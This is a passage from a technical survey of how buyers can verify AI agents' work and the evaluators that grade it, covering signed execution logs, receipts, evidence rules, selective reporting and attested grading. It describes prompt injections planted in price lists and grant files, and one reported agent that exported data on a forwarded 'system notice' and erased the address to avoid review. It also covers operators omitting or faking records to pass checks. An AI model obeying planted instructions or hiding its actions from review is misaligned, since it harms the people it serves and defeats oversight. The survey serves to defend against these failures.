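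| An outsider edits run-0193 in the log | The payload check fails, or the signature check fails if the outsider changed the header as well |
| The operator edits run-0193 and signs it again | The four checks pass, but the chain hash differs from the one in the evaluation record |
| The operator deletes run-0193 | The record is missing, and the next one fails the numbering check |
| The provider presents the score with run-0207 | The identifier and chain hash do not match |
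| The provider writes run-0207 into the evaluation record | The evaluator's signature fails |

A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. Emirdag asks for a hash of the "raw output", which is somewhat ambiguous when the output is text inside a data file, where quotation marks surround it. Two honest programs that handled the quotation marks differently would get completely different hashes for the same word. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), a proposal for another record format, requires programs to hash the text without the surrounding quotation marks, so for the text hello they hash only the five letters.

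The evaluator's operator could also register the evaluation record in a transparency log, since SCITT allows independent auditors and reviewers to issue statements. It could not send this record to Emirdag's custodian, which must reject anything that is not an AgentInteractionRecord. SCITT also groups statements by subject, and in Emirdag's profile the subject is the agent. A search by subject would return every run of that agent, so the evaluation record still has to identify the run it covers.

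### Who holds the log

If the provider's operator keeps its own log and there is no custodian, the operator can rewrite run-0193, recompute every later chain hash and sign all the records again. The new log will pass every check. The buyer can detect the change only because its evaluation record still contains the old chain hash. A buyer with no earlier copy of any hash could not detect it. One signed score therefore protects the log up to the run it covers, but not the runs after it.

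A custodian's receipts provide such an outside copy for every record. The operator can't withdraw them, and a dishonest custodian still can't forge the operator's signature. Emirdag notes that the protection against tampering fails if one entity is both operator and custodian, but assumes that the custodian is independent and honest and gives no test for either. A buyer would have to check who owns and pays the custodian, as it would for an evaluator.

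A dishonest custodian could also show the buyer one version of the log and an auditor another. To prevent this, Emirdag relies on SCITT's requirement that everyone see the same sequence. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, cautions that registration alone does not protect someone who holds a receipt offline. That protection also requires consistency proofs and somebody to monitor the log. This caution seems justified, because a receipt shows that a record is in a log, but the buyer has to compare logs with others to learn whether they see the same one.

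Outside custody is not always possible, for example in industrial control systems with no connection to outside networks. For these systems, Morrow and Sogomonian (2026), in *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems*, propose a local append-only log that the acting system cannot modify, with the verification key supplied through a separate channel. The operator can periodically export the log to an external auditor. This protects the log from the agent, but the operator still controls the site and the equipment, so between exports the auditor must largely trust the operator.

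### Events left out and false entries

A custodian protects a record only after it arrives, and the provider's operator decides what to send. Suppose the provider agent read on a news page that supplier 4 was closing its factory, but recommended that supplier anyway. If the operator leaves the page visit out of the tool calls, the record will still be correctly signed, numbered and chained. The evaluator agent may give full marks for thorough research because it never learns about the page.

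Emirdag argues that a gap in the sequence numbers is evidence of suppression even when an attacker controls the software that captures the actions. This works for a record that received a number and then disappeared, but an action the software never captured has no number, so its absence leaves no gap. The same applies to whole runs. If an operator records and submits only its best run, the discarded runs leave no gap either.

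Toraman notes that readers can detect a deletion between two records they have, but not one from the end of the log. A log with 40 records looks the same whether or not there was once a 41st. The buyer can ask a custodian for the number of the latest record it admitted, but has no such check if the operator keeps the only copy.

Agents can leave out influences as well as actions. If the report-writing agent copied half its text from an old report by another agent, it could omit the task that produced the old report from its list of parents. Nennemann acknowledges that no mechanism can force an agent to declare every parent.

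Nennemann states that the tokens are self-asserted, so a provider can sign false entries as easily as true ones. The signature does not verify that the task took place, that the hashes belong to the data the agent processed, or that the agent did what it claims. For example, a provider could list ten visits to price lists and supply hashes of ten invented pages. The evaluator agent might catch this by asking for the pages behind the hashes and comparing them with the live ones, but prices may have changed in the meantime, and the provider can always claim that they did.

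Execution records are more trustworthy when a separate program makes them. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele warn that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. An evaluator could reasonably give more weight to a log from a proxy that a third party runs between the agent and the web. Their format has an optional field for naming the tool that made the record, but that name is only the signer's claim unless hardware attestation confirms which program was running.

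An entry can also be false without anyone being dishonest. Morrow and Sogomonian describe an industrial system that receives a configuration change. The affected service fails to restart, but the system that ordered the change gets confirmation that the command was sent. They propose a receipt in which the executing system records the outcome and signs it, so the receipt covers the restart as well as the command. If that system mistakenly detects the service as running, it will sign a false receipt.

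Morrow and Sogomonian leave it to whoever relies on the receipt to compare the claimed outcome with the expected one, and add that outside evidence may not always be available. An evaluator agent with access to the system could make this comparison, for instance by querying the service itself, much as NorthCUA's evaluator opens the exported PDF. Toraman separates three claims that a phrase like "real-world outcome" combines, any of which can be false while the others are true: that a named person authorised this exact action beforehand, that a machine reported a result, and that the physical effect occurred.

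### A second signature from the caller

In the XAIP format, the agent signs a receipt for each call that lists the identities of the agent and the caller, the tool, hashes of the task and result, a success flag, the duration and the time. The caller, the party that delegated the work, can then sign exactly the same text. In xkumakichi's example, an agent translates a short greeting into Japanese in 142 milliseconds, and both parties sign the receipt.

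For the supplier report, the manufacturer would be the caller. The provider agent sends it the text to sign, and the manufacturer's private key never leaves its own system. Before signing, the manufacturer should confirm that the receipt names it as the caller and that the task hash matches the instruction it gave. If it refuses to sign, the provider publishes the receipt with only the provider's signature. The caller's signature makes it harder for a provider to invent satisfied customers, because a made-up receipt would lack it.

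xkumakichi is explicit about what two valid signatures leave open. They tie both parties to the same record, but do not establish that either one observed every field, that the work was correct or that the two did not collude. The manufacturer knows what it ordered and what it received, but it did not watch the searches. Its signature does not even imply that it checked the result hash, unless the rules of the particular deployment require that. The success flag means only that the call met the agent's own criterion for success, so a report that recommends the wrong supplier can carry it.

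The two signatures also count as two observers only if different parties control the keys. A caller that signs whatever it receives adds a signature without checking the record.

XAIP receipts also have no unique identifier, so an evaluation record would have to refer to one by a hash of the receipt or its signature. Two runs with identical values in every field, including the timestamp to the millisecond, would produce the same receipt and signature, so they could not be told apart, though this should be rare.

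Collusion defeats all of these formats, though each additional independent signer adds another party that would have to collude. A provider and a friendly customer can co-sign receipts for jobs that never took place. Several agents can build a false history of tokens that refer to one another, so Nennemann recommends using an independent ledger, comparing several copies, and having auditors check the graph against the expected workflow. An operator and its custodian can fabricate or suppress records together, which Emirdag calls the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system.

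xkumakichi mentions that the signer could instead be the service the agent called, or an intermediary between the agent and its tools. If supplier 4's web server signed the price list it sent, the evaluator agent would have much better evidence of what the provider agent saw than the provider could create itself. But for the supplier comparison, ten cardboard-box manufacturers would have to add signing to their websites.

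## The EIO-Agents record and the evidence behind a score

A signed execution record can show that the provider agent sent an email, but someone still has to decide what that proves. The agent may have followed an instruction it should have ignored, or the buyer may have asked for the email. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026), an open specification with two parts, proposes rules for this decision. The Evaluation Intelligence Ontology (EIO) defines what counts as evidence and what each kind of evidence can establish. The Portable Evaluation Record (PER) stores one evaluation made under those definitions.

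The specification divides an evaluation into five parts:

evidence → predicate → claim → proof → decision

Evidence is something in the archive of the run, such as a tool call or a sentence from the agent's answer. A predicate is a standard definition of one behaviour, for example acting on an instruction from an untrusted source. EIO has 58 predicates, each with a version number, so two evaluators who report the same one should mean the same thing. A claim applies a predicate to a specific part of a run and cites evidence for it. Software then computes the claim's proof status, which is PROVEN or UNPROVEN. The decision is PASS, REVIEW or BLOCK.

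Bousetouane designed the decision as advice on whether to release an agent. A buyer could apply most of the same rules to a single piece of work.

### Evidence about a planted instruction

Suppose supplier 7 has hidden an instruction in its price list telling any AI agent that reads it to email the competing quotes to supplier 7. When the provider agent opens the list during its comparison, does it follow the instruction?

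The relevant predicate is untrusted-instruction-execution. Each predicate has an evidence contract, which lists what a claim must cite. For this predicate, a claim must cite the planted text and something the agent did. The contract forbids using the planted text as proof, because it shows only that someone attempted an attack.

| Evidence in the archive | Can it show what the agent did? |
|---|---|
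| The planted line in the price list | No, it is context |
| The agent's call to its email tool, addressed to supplier 7 | Yes |
| The email tool's reply that the message went out | Only if the claim also cites the call |
| "I have sent the quotes", word for word from the agent's answer | Yes |
| A reference to the answer as a whole | No, it only gives the location |
| A quotation from an evaluator model that appears nowhere in the run | No |

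Bousetouane calls evidence that can show the agent's behaviour "witnessing". Each piece of evidence r has a type κ(r), a source σ(r) and an anchor α(r), which records how precisely the reference locates it. The witness rule is

witness(r) = [κ(r) ∈ K⁺] ∧ [σ(r) ∈ S⁺] ∧ [σ(r) ∈ Γ(κ(r))] ∧ paired(r)

K⁺ is the set of types that can prove behaviour, S⁺ is the set of sources that may supply evidence of it, and Γ(κ(r)) is the set of sources that fit the type of r. The last condition, paired(r), applies only to tool results, which need the matching call. Of the 110 combinations of type and source, 11 satisfy the rule outright and three more satisfy it with a paired call.

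Proof also requires a precise location:

wa(r) = witness(r) ∧ α(r) ∈ {exact, casefold, receipt, computed}

The reference must point to exact words, to words that match apart from capital letters, to a tool receipt or to a computed value.

The software determines the witness status itself and rejects any record that gives a different one. But it can't tell whether the archive is genuine or complete, so it would miss an email call that the provider's operator left out of the execution record. A word-for-word quotation also has limited value, since an agent can report an email it never sent.

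### When a claim counts as proven

For a claim c, the proof rule is

proven(c) ⇔ d(c) ∈ {deterministic, human} ∧ (∃ r ∈ E(c): wa(r)) ∧ (φ(c) = exact ∨ β(c) = CONFIRMED)

Here d(c) is who or what decided the claim, and E(c) is the evidence the claim cites. Ordinary code or an identified person must have made the decision. At least one piece of evidence must be witnessing and precisely located. The third condition concerns how closely the observation φ(c) matches the predicate, and whether the behaviour recurred when the evaluator reran the scenario, written β(c).

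Code can check that the provider agent emailed the quotes to the address in the planted line. This doesn't quite show that the agent obeyed the line, because it might have had another reason to write to supplier 7. Bousetouane calls this narrower kind of observation a proxy. A proxy proves the claim only if the behaviour recurs in every re-run, whereas an exact observation needs no re-run. The evaluator's operator, or whoever writes the software that converts its results, declares whether an observation is exact or a proxy. A proxy carelessly declared exact would therefore count as proof without any re-runs.

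One of the paper's reference runs tested a credit-underwriting agent in a 40-turn conversation. At turn 5, the user's message contained a forwarded "system notice" with instructions to export data to an outside email address and then delete the address from the agent's working note. The agent replied that it had processed the export and would remove the address "to prevent any review issues". Code found the tool call, and the behaviour recurred in all five re-runs, so the claim was PROVEN and the decision was BLOCK.

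An exam-grading agent also carried out a planted instruction, but did not repeat it in five re-runs. The claim stayed UNPROVEN and the decision was REVIEW. The violation capped both agents' readiness scores at 49 out of 100; they would otherwise have been 65.3 and 65.0. A buyer who saw only the scores could not have told the two cases apart.

The re-run requirement is useful for deciding whether to release an agent because it helps separate a stable weakness from a rare lapse. It is less suitable for accepting one finished job. If the provider agent leaked the quotes once, the leak has already harmed the manufacturer, whether or not the agent would do it again. The record does keep the original occurrence and its evidence for the human reviewer.

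### Seven states for a claim

Every claim has one of seven states. The table applies them to the planted line.

| State | Example |
|---|---|
| APPLICABLE_PASS | The agent read the line and did not act on it |
| APPLICABLE_FAIL | The agent emailed the quotes to supplier 7 |
| NOT_APPLICABLE | No document in the run contained a planted instruction |
| UNRESOLVED | The evidence does not settle whether the agent acted on the line |
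| EVIDENCE_INVALID | The verdict rests on a quotation that no source contains |
| EVIDENCE_INCOMPLETE | Some of the evidence needed for a verdict is missing |
| EVALUATOR_ERROR | The evaluator's software crashed |

Only the first two states affect the score. The last three record a failure of the evaluation, much like AgentEval's INVALID, and don't count against the provider agent, but an unknown result never counts as a pass.

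The credit-underwriting record contains 243 claims. Of these, 93 passed, 14 failed, 87 did not apply, and 49 had invalid evidence. A system that counted everything except a failure as a pass would have reported 229 passes instead of 93.

The rule for the decision is less strict than the rule for individual claims. The decision is PASS unless a condition counts against the agent, such as a score below the required minimum or a breach of the evaluation's policy. The metrics exclude unresolved claims, so an evaluation that settled five claims out of 100, all in the agent's favour, could end in PASS if its policy set no minimum for coverage. The record has to list the required checks that the evaluation did not meet, with a reason for each, so the buyer can discover the problem by reading the rest of the record.

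### Why a jury of models can't block

Code can check whether an email went out, but it can hardly judge whether a recommendation follows from the facts. EIO leaves such questions to a language model or to a jury of several. The proof rule does not accept a model's decision, so these claims stay UNPROVEN however many jurors agree. This limits their effect on the final decision:

effect of a condition = BLOCK if it rests on a PROVEN failure or a declared prohibited use, otherwise REVIEW

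decision = the most severe effect, or PASS if there are no conditions

Suppose the provider agent sent the quotes to a different address at supplier 7, so the code that looked for the planted address found nothing. Nine jurors read the email call and all conclude that the agent obeyed the line. Their claim is a valid failure with good evidence, but it can lead only to REVIEW at most. If a person examines the same call and agrees, the claim can become PROVEN and lead to BLOCK.

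Bousetouane's reference runs give one reason for this caution. In the three runs with real agents, the jury made 77 decisions without admissible evidence, and 70 of them relied only on a juror's quotation that software could not find in any source.

Agreement among jurors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labelled. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

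n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have done so 99.99% of the time.

Newer models share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues caution that n_eff doesn't predict accuracy. The three models had an n_eff of about 1.4, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, yet their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time.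 Ten judges based on weaker models had an n_eff of 3.75 and were right only 60.3% of the time.

These findings support the rule that a larger jury does not turn a judgement into proof, but they don't fully justify treating code differently. Under the proof rule, a program can prove a claim without meeting any minimum accuracy, while a unanimous jury that is right nine times out of ten never can. Programs can also be badly wrong, as Gao's plain checker was when evidence was missing.

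The rule also has a drawback when only a model or a person can detect the harm. In a third reference run, which tested a healthcare-operations agent, 30 of the 34 findings came from the jury, none of the 34 was PROVEN, and the decision was REVIEW. Bousetouane gives a fabricated clinical fact as an example of a harm that code can't detect, and argues that REVIEW still prevents release until a person has decided. This depends on a person doing the review. A payment system that released the money unless it received a BLOCK would pay for work the whole jury had rejected.

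Most of the manufacturer's questions about the supplier report are of this kind, including whether the recommendation is sensible. For a buyer, the more serious gap may be that a PASS requires no proven success, even though a BLOCK normally requires a proven failure. The proof rule therefore doesn't prevent a lenient jury from approving a poor report.

### Rebuilding the record

Anyone who has the evaluation bundle can rebuild the record from it. The bundle contains the sources from the run, the evidence, the claims and the jurors' votes. The verification works like this:

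1. The software recomputes the references and hashes that point into the sources.
2. It applies the EIO rules again to obtain the proof statuses, scores and decision.
3. It writes the rebuilt record in a canonical form, which fixes details such as the order of fields and the way numbers appear.
4. It hashes the result and compares this digest with the published one.

The digest is

per_sha256 = "sha256:" ‖ SHA-256(JCS(R))

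where R is the record and JCS the canonical form. The verifier needs the same version of the software, because a later version may produce a different record from the same bundle.

Bousetouane tested this by changing the decision in the credit-underwriting record from BLOCK to PASS. Three checks failed because the altered record still listed conditions for a BLOCK, its decision did not follow from those conditions, and the rebuilt record had different bytes. Only the third check required the bundle.

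Rebuilding starts from the stored claims and votes. It does not run the provider agent or question the jury again, so it can't show that either would behave the same way again. It also can't show that the run took place, because a record made from an invented bundle can pass every check.

PER records do not yet include signatures, although Bousetouane plans to add them. Until then, the evaluator's operator would have to sign the digest separately.

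Access to the bundle may be the harder problem in practice. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), an analysis of public evaluation results, found that nearly all the results lack the information needed to rerun the evaluation. The gap is widest where developers report on their own models.

The evidence for EIO-Agents comes from one group. Bousetouane discloses that he is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which maintains both the specification and the testing system that produced the three reference runs. He wrote a fourth bundle by hand for a fictional evaluator. These examples show that the software applies its rules consistently. None of them compares the PROVEN findings with the judgement of outside experts, and Bousetouane states that PROVEN means a finding is proven under the EIO rules, not that it is true.

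### Ten attempts and one pass

A provider can also mislead a buyer with a perfectly genuine record by leaving out the others. Suppose a provider agent produces only bad reports, and the evaluator agent has a false acceptance rate of 20%. If each report has the same independent chance of passing, the probability of at least one pass in n attempts is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

| Bad reports submitted | Chance of at least one pass |
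|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

A pass is weaker evidence of competence when providers can submit several reports and show buyers only the best result. Suppose there are 100 competent providers, whose reports are always good, and 100 incompetent ones, whose reports are always bad. The evaluator passes 90% of good reports and 20% of bad ones. If each provider submits one report, 90 competent and 20 incompetent providers get a pass on average, so a provider with a pass is competent 82% of the time. If each submits ten reports and shows only the best result, practically all 100 competent providers have a pass, but so do about 89 incompetent ones. A provider with a pass is then competent only 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% a buyer would get by choosing at random.

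With all ten results, the buyer could easily tell competent providers from incompetent ones, because competent providers would average nine passes and incompetent ones would average two.

The 89% figure assumes ten separate reports. Submitting the same report ten times would usually help the provider less, because an evaluator that noticed the mistake once will probably notice it again. If a fifth of bad reports always pass and the rest never do, ten checks of one bad report give it only a 20% chance of passing. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise distinguishes repeated checks of one answer from checks of newly generated answers.

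The same can apply to separate attempts at one task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a small language model that solved maths problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. False passes probably cluster in a similar way, since some mistakes are easy to spot and others fool nearly everyone. Iyengar also reports that about a third of 11,015 wrong answers to another set of maths problems got past at least six of eight judge models. If the chance of a false pass varies from task to task around an average of 20%, ten attempts produce at least one false pass less than 89% of the time.

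A provider can also beat 89% if it sees the evaluator's reasons after each rejection, because it can fix only the mistakes the evaluator noticed and leave the rest.

AI developers have already benefited from this kind of selection. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. Some developers could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released its Llama 4 models.

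The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error, so a developer who published only the higher score would have gained from luck alone. In a simulation with versions of varying quality, the best of 20 scored about 50 points more than a single submission. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The researchers recommend that the website permanently publish every submitted score.

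### Qualification Statements and the complete campaign

An Internet-Draft from July 2026 would make complete reporting part of the record format. Schrock (2026), in *Portable Agent Qualification Statements for Consequential Actions*, separates three claims that a word like "approved" can easily combine:

- Observation: the agent obtained these results in these tests.
- Qualification: the results satisfy a particular policy for a particular assignment.
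- Authorization: the agent may carry out this exact action now.

Suppose an agent compared suppliers correctly in 46 out of 50 tests. A manufacturer that requires 45 correct comparisons would consider it qualified to compare suppliers, while one that requires 48 would not, although both accept the test result. Neither manufacturer's decision about that qualification would authorize the agent to place a €40,000 order.

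The code, model, prompt, tools and environment together identify the tested agent. If any of these changes, the agent needs a new qualification unless the policy explicitly covered that change. If the supplier can quietly redirect a model name to a newer version, that name is normally not enough to identify the agent.

The tests form a campaign, and its record includes the evaluator's identity, the version of the test suite, the results in order, the start and finish times, and a digest of the whole set. If someone removes a failed test, the digest changes and the qualification becomes invalid. A qualification expires, and its issuer can revoke it earlier. If the buyer's software can't obtain something it needs, such as the current status, the result is INDETERMINATE and the buyer must treat the agent as not qualified.

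The buyer decides in advance which evaluators, policies and signing keys to accept, and may not take these solely from the files the provider presents. Schrock acknowledges that a compromised evaluator can still sign false observations. The only implementation he describes comes from his own team.

The digest prevents selective reporting within a campaign if the buyer knows which tests belong to it or someone else already holds the original digest. Otherwise, a dishonest evaluator could drop the failures before calculating the digest. The digest also can't reveal an undisclosed campaign. A provider could make ten slightly different versions of its prompt, which would count as ten different agents, run a complete campaign for each, and present only the one that passed.

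This again calls for a list of evaluations fixed before the results are known. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a review of how AI developers report tests for chemical and biological risks, similarly suggests that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than expected.

For the supplier report, the manufacturer could name the evaluator in the contract and allow one submission. It could also require the evaluator's operator to register each submission in a transparency log before evaluating it. A rejected report would then leave an entry without a passing score. The provider could still test its reports on a private copy of the same evaluator model without those tests appearing in the log.

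## Attested grading and proof of which evaluator ran

A log of every submission shows how often a provider tried, but not whether the evaluator's operator swapped in a cheaper model to grade the reports. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), an Internet-Draft for signed records of model decisions, states that a valid receipt does not establish that the claimed model ran. To check which model ran, a buyer can rely on hardware that identifies the program it runs, ask for a mathematical proof of the computation, or have someone repeat the evaluation.

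### Seven checks in eerful

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. ETHGlobal's *eerful*, a Python project from a 2026 hackathon, runs language-model graders inside TEEs and implements a protocol called Enhanced Evaluation Receipts. Each receipt contains a hash of the evaluator bundle (the criteria, prompt and model), a hash of the input, and a signed attestation from the grading run.

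Anyone can check a receipt in seven steps. For the supplier report, they would work roughly like this:

| Check | What the buyer's software does |
|---|---|
| Bundle hash | Fetches the evaluator bundle, hashes it and compares the result with the receipt |
| Input commitment | Hashes the supplier report and compares the result with the receipt |
| Signature | Verifies the signature on the grading result |
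| Provider attestation | Confirms that the attestation from the TEE's operator contains the signing key |
| Freshness | Rejects a receipt that is too old |
| Signer authorisation | Confirms that the buyer accepts this signer |
| Policy match | Compares the receipt with the buyer's requirements |

In the project's example of a trading agent, a policy for simulated trades might require one receipt, while a policy for real-money trades might require four from different attestation providers. In the demonstration, a malicious tool response leads the agent to propose a bad trade, and the software blocks it before execution.

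The project is at an early stage. Its fourth check covers the attestation's structure and the signing key inside it, but the software does not yet trace the attestation back to the chip makers, Intel or NVIDIA, so someone could forge a correctly formatted attestation containing their own key. For now, a receipt seems to depend much more on the buyer's list of accepted signers than on the hardware. According to the project page, four distinct signers may not exist yet, in which case the software blocks every real trade.

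### Safety tests inside an enclave

The research behind such receipts is more developed. *Laminator* (2024) used Intel's SGX enclaves, an early type of TEE, to attest to properties of machine-learning models. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for safety tests in which the model's developer and the auditor do not trust each other. The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't prepare for them.

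1. The TEE starts from a published program image and generates a new pair of keys. The secure chip signs a statement containing the image's hash and the new public key.
2. The developer and the auditor compare the hash with the one they expect and check the chip's signature. Each then sends encrypted files that only this TEE can open.
3. The TEE decrypts the model and the tests, hashes them, runs the tests and produces a single result.
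4. The chip signs a second statement, which the TEE publishes in a transparency log.

The second statement has the form A(M, AC, AD → R), where M is the model, AC the audit code, AD the audit data and R the result. It contains hashes of the secret files, so a reader can tell that the result belongs to a particular model and test without seeing either. Because the researchers also publish the build scripts, anyone can rebuild the program image and confirm that its hash matches.

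The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each to fit the available memory. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compared the enclave setup with an ordinary processor using the same number of cores, and with a graphics processor (GPU) running the model at higher precision.

| Measurement | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
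|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At the enclave's speed, a verdict of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) would take about nine minutes. The enclave cost 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7, but the table shows that this is the ratio for the ordinary processor. Protection roughly doubled the cost, and the rest came from running without a GPU.

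### Large models on protected GPUs

Newer GPUs have largely removed this obstacle. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared otherwise identical runs with and without confidential computing on a machine with eight B200 GPUs. With a 229-billion-parameter model, the protection reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. But with standard software settings, the loss could reach 30 to 40%.

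Much of that larger loss comes from the encrypted channel that carries commands to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds per command. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, each step took 2.41 times as long with protection as without it. When the software recorded the whole sequence and submitted it as one command, each step took 1.04 times as long. Traffic between GPUs is also encrypted, and the resulting slowdown is harder to avoid.

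Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so an independent test would be useful. Their figures broadly match the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), which reports less than 7% overhead for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that processors with special matrix instructions can be more cost-efficient than protected H100 GPUs.

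None of these measurements shows that the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assume it is secure, and they leave out attestation and startup time. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern deployed models, no vendor yet sells a certificate that ties each output to its input, its model and the TEE configuration.

### A secret rubric for grant applications

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the approach of Schnabl and colleagues to grading submitted work. A funding agency wants to keep its rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to it, while a rejected applicant wants evidence that the agency used the same rubric for everyone. The paper presents a design without a tested implementation.

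Before the evaluations begin, the agency publishes a signed manifest with hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software. The TEE later produces a record for each application:

B = E ‖ Sign(E), where E = {H_orig, H_can, H_I, H_O, M, A, τ, O}

H_orig is the hash of the submitted file, and H_can is the hash of a cleaned text version. H_I covers everything the model received, and H_O covers its output O. M is the hardware's measurement of the loaded model, rubric and program. A is the attestation report, and τ is a timestamp from an outside authority.

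A reader with the record and the manifest can check that:

1. The attestation signature leads back to the chip manufacturer.
2. The measurement matches the manifest.
3. The output matches its hash.
4. The original file matches the one the agency received.
5. The timestamp comes from a trusted authority and predates any complaint.

The cleaning step removes hidden text, such as an instruction in white letters to award full marks, and the record lists anything suspicious. Cleaning happens outside the TEE, so the attestation doesn't cover it. If the cleaning software dropped a page, all five checks could still pass. An auditor would have to repeat the conversion from the original file to detect the missing page.

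The manifest also needs an independent keeper, because an agency that controlled it could approve a new rubric halfway through a funding round. Bicakci's design would make such a change visible by putting the manifest in a transparency log.

### Receipts for single model calls

Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a standard format for one request to one model. It is an Internet-Draft that expires on 6 January 2027. The program inside the TEE signs the receipt, and Tsyrulnikov distinguishes the fields a reader can verify from those that are only the program's word:

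| Field | How a reader can check it |
|---|---|
| model_hash | Compare it with a known hash of the model's files |
| request_hash | Hash the exact request, including the prompt, rubric and report |
| response_hash | Hash the verdict |
| enclave_measurements | Compare them with the hardware's attestation document |
| model_id, time of issue, execution time | No independent check |

The reader checks the receipt's structure, its signature, and its fields, then applies their own policy. A receipt that passes all four checks could still come from an ordinary computer. To establish that it came from a TEE, the reader must also verify the hardware's attestation document, confirm that the document contains the signing key, and decide whether the measured program is acceptable.

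Even then, the conclusion depends on the hardware working as specified and on the program hashing the data it processed. The two hashes alone don't prove that the response came from the model. A badly written program could attach the hash of one report to the verdict on another, so somebody has to review the program behind the measurement.

The format has two gaps that matter for evaluator agents. First, a receipt covers only the processor's TEE, and the draft forbids presenting it as evidence that a GPU was protected, although large models usually need GPUs. Second, an evaluator agent makes many model calls as it opens price lists and checks certificates, but version 1 of the format cannot chain receipts. A set of valid receipts could therefore omit the call in which the agent found a serious error.

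### Who holds the machine

TEEs keep the cloud company's software away from the evaluation, but whoever has the machine can attack it physically. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, distinguishes a TEE in a Google data centre from one in a network that anyone can join. The author says such a network could not be trusted with a billion dollars, but expects that to change.

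Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several kinds of TEE, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off but raises the risk of a leak, because one broken TEE is enough to expose the model. The four receipts in eerful involve a similar trade-off. They also offer less protection if all four providers use the same chip, since one flaw could then compromise them all.

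### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The researchers wrote the central step as

Prove(pk, W, x, y) → π

where pk is a large key prepared for this model, W the secret weights, x the input, y the output and π the proof. The proof comes with a hash of the weights. A reader can therefore confirm that the same model produced every answer in a benchmark, and can later demand a proof that this model also answered their own question.

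Checking a proof is quick, but producing one is very slow. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, producing one proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte key, while verifying it took 2.69 seconds. Llama-3.1-8B has 32,000 times as many parameters. Each generated token needs its own proof, so even with the smaller model, one machine producing proofs one after another would take 16 days for a 500-token verdict.

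South and colleagues proposed delivering the answer immediately and producing the proof afterwards, or only when somebody challenges the answer. The user then doesn't have to wait for the proof, but each proof still takes just as much computation. Faster methods have appeared since, but Bicakci still considers proofs too computationally demanding to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

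### Re-running the job and splitting the dispute

A sceptical buyer can also give the same model, prompt and report to someone else and compare the results. This requires no special hardware, but repeating every evaluation doubles the cost. Occasional checks are enough if the evaluator's operator deposits money that it loses when a challenger proves it wrong.

Suppose a cheaper model saves the operator €5 per evaluation and challengers re-run one evaluation in ten. Cheating loses money on average once the stake exceeds €45, because at that point the expected loss (0.1 × €45) equals the expected saving (0.9 × €5). The stake would have to be much larger to deter an operator from cheating for a bribe from the provider.

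AgentChain, a project for verifying outsourced computation, describes such a system in the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, an Ethereum standard whose validation registry can record the outcome. A worker locks up collateral and submits the result with a hash that commits to the computation's state. Anyone can challenge the result for 24 hours, or up to 48 when the network is congested.

The two parties then narrow down their disagreement. They divide the computation into eight equal sections and compare hashes of its state at each boundary. They agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one, so there must be a first section that begins with agreement and ends with disagreement. They divide that section into eight and repeat the comparison. With four billion steps, the disputed section shrinks to 500 million steps after one round, 62.5 million after two and about 7.8 million after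 three. The number of rounds needed is

⌈log₈ 4,000,000,000⌉ = 11

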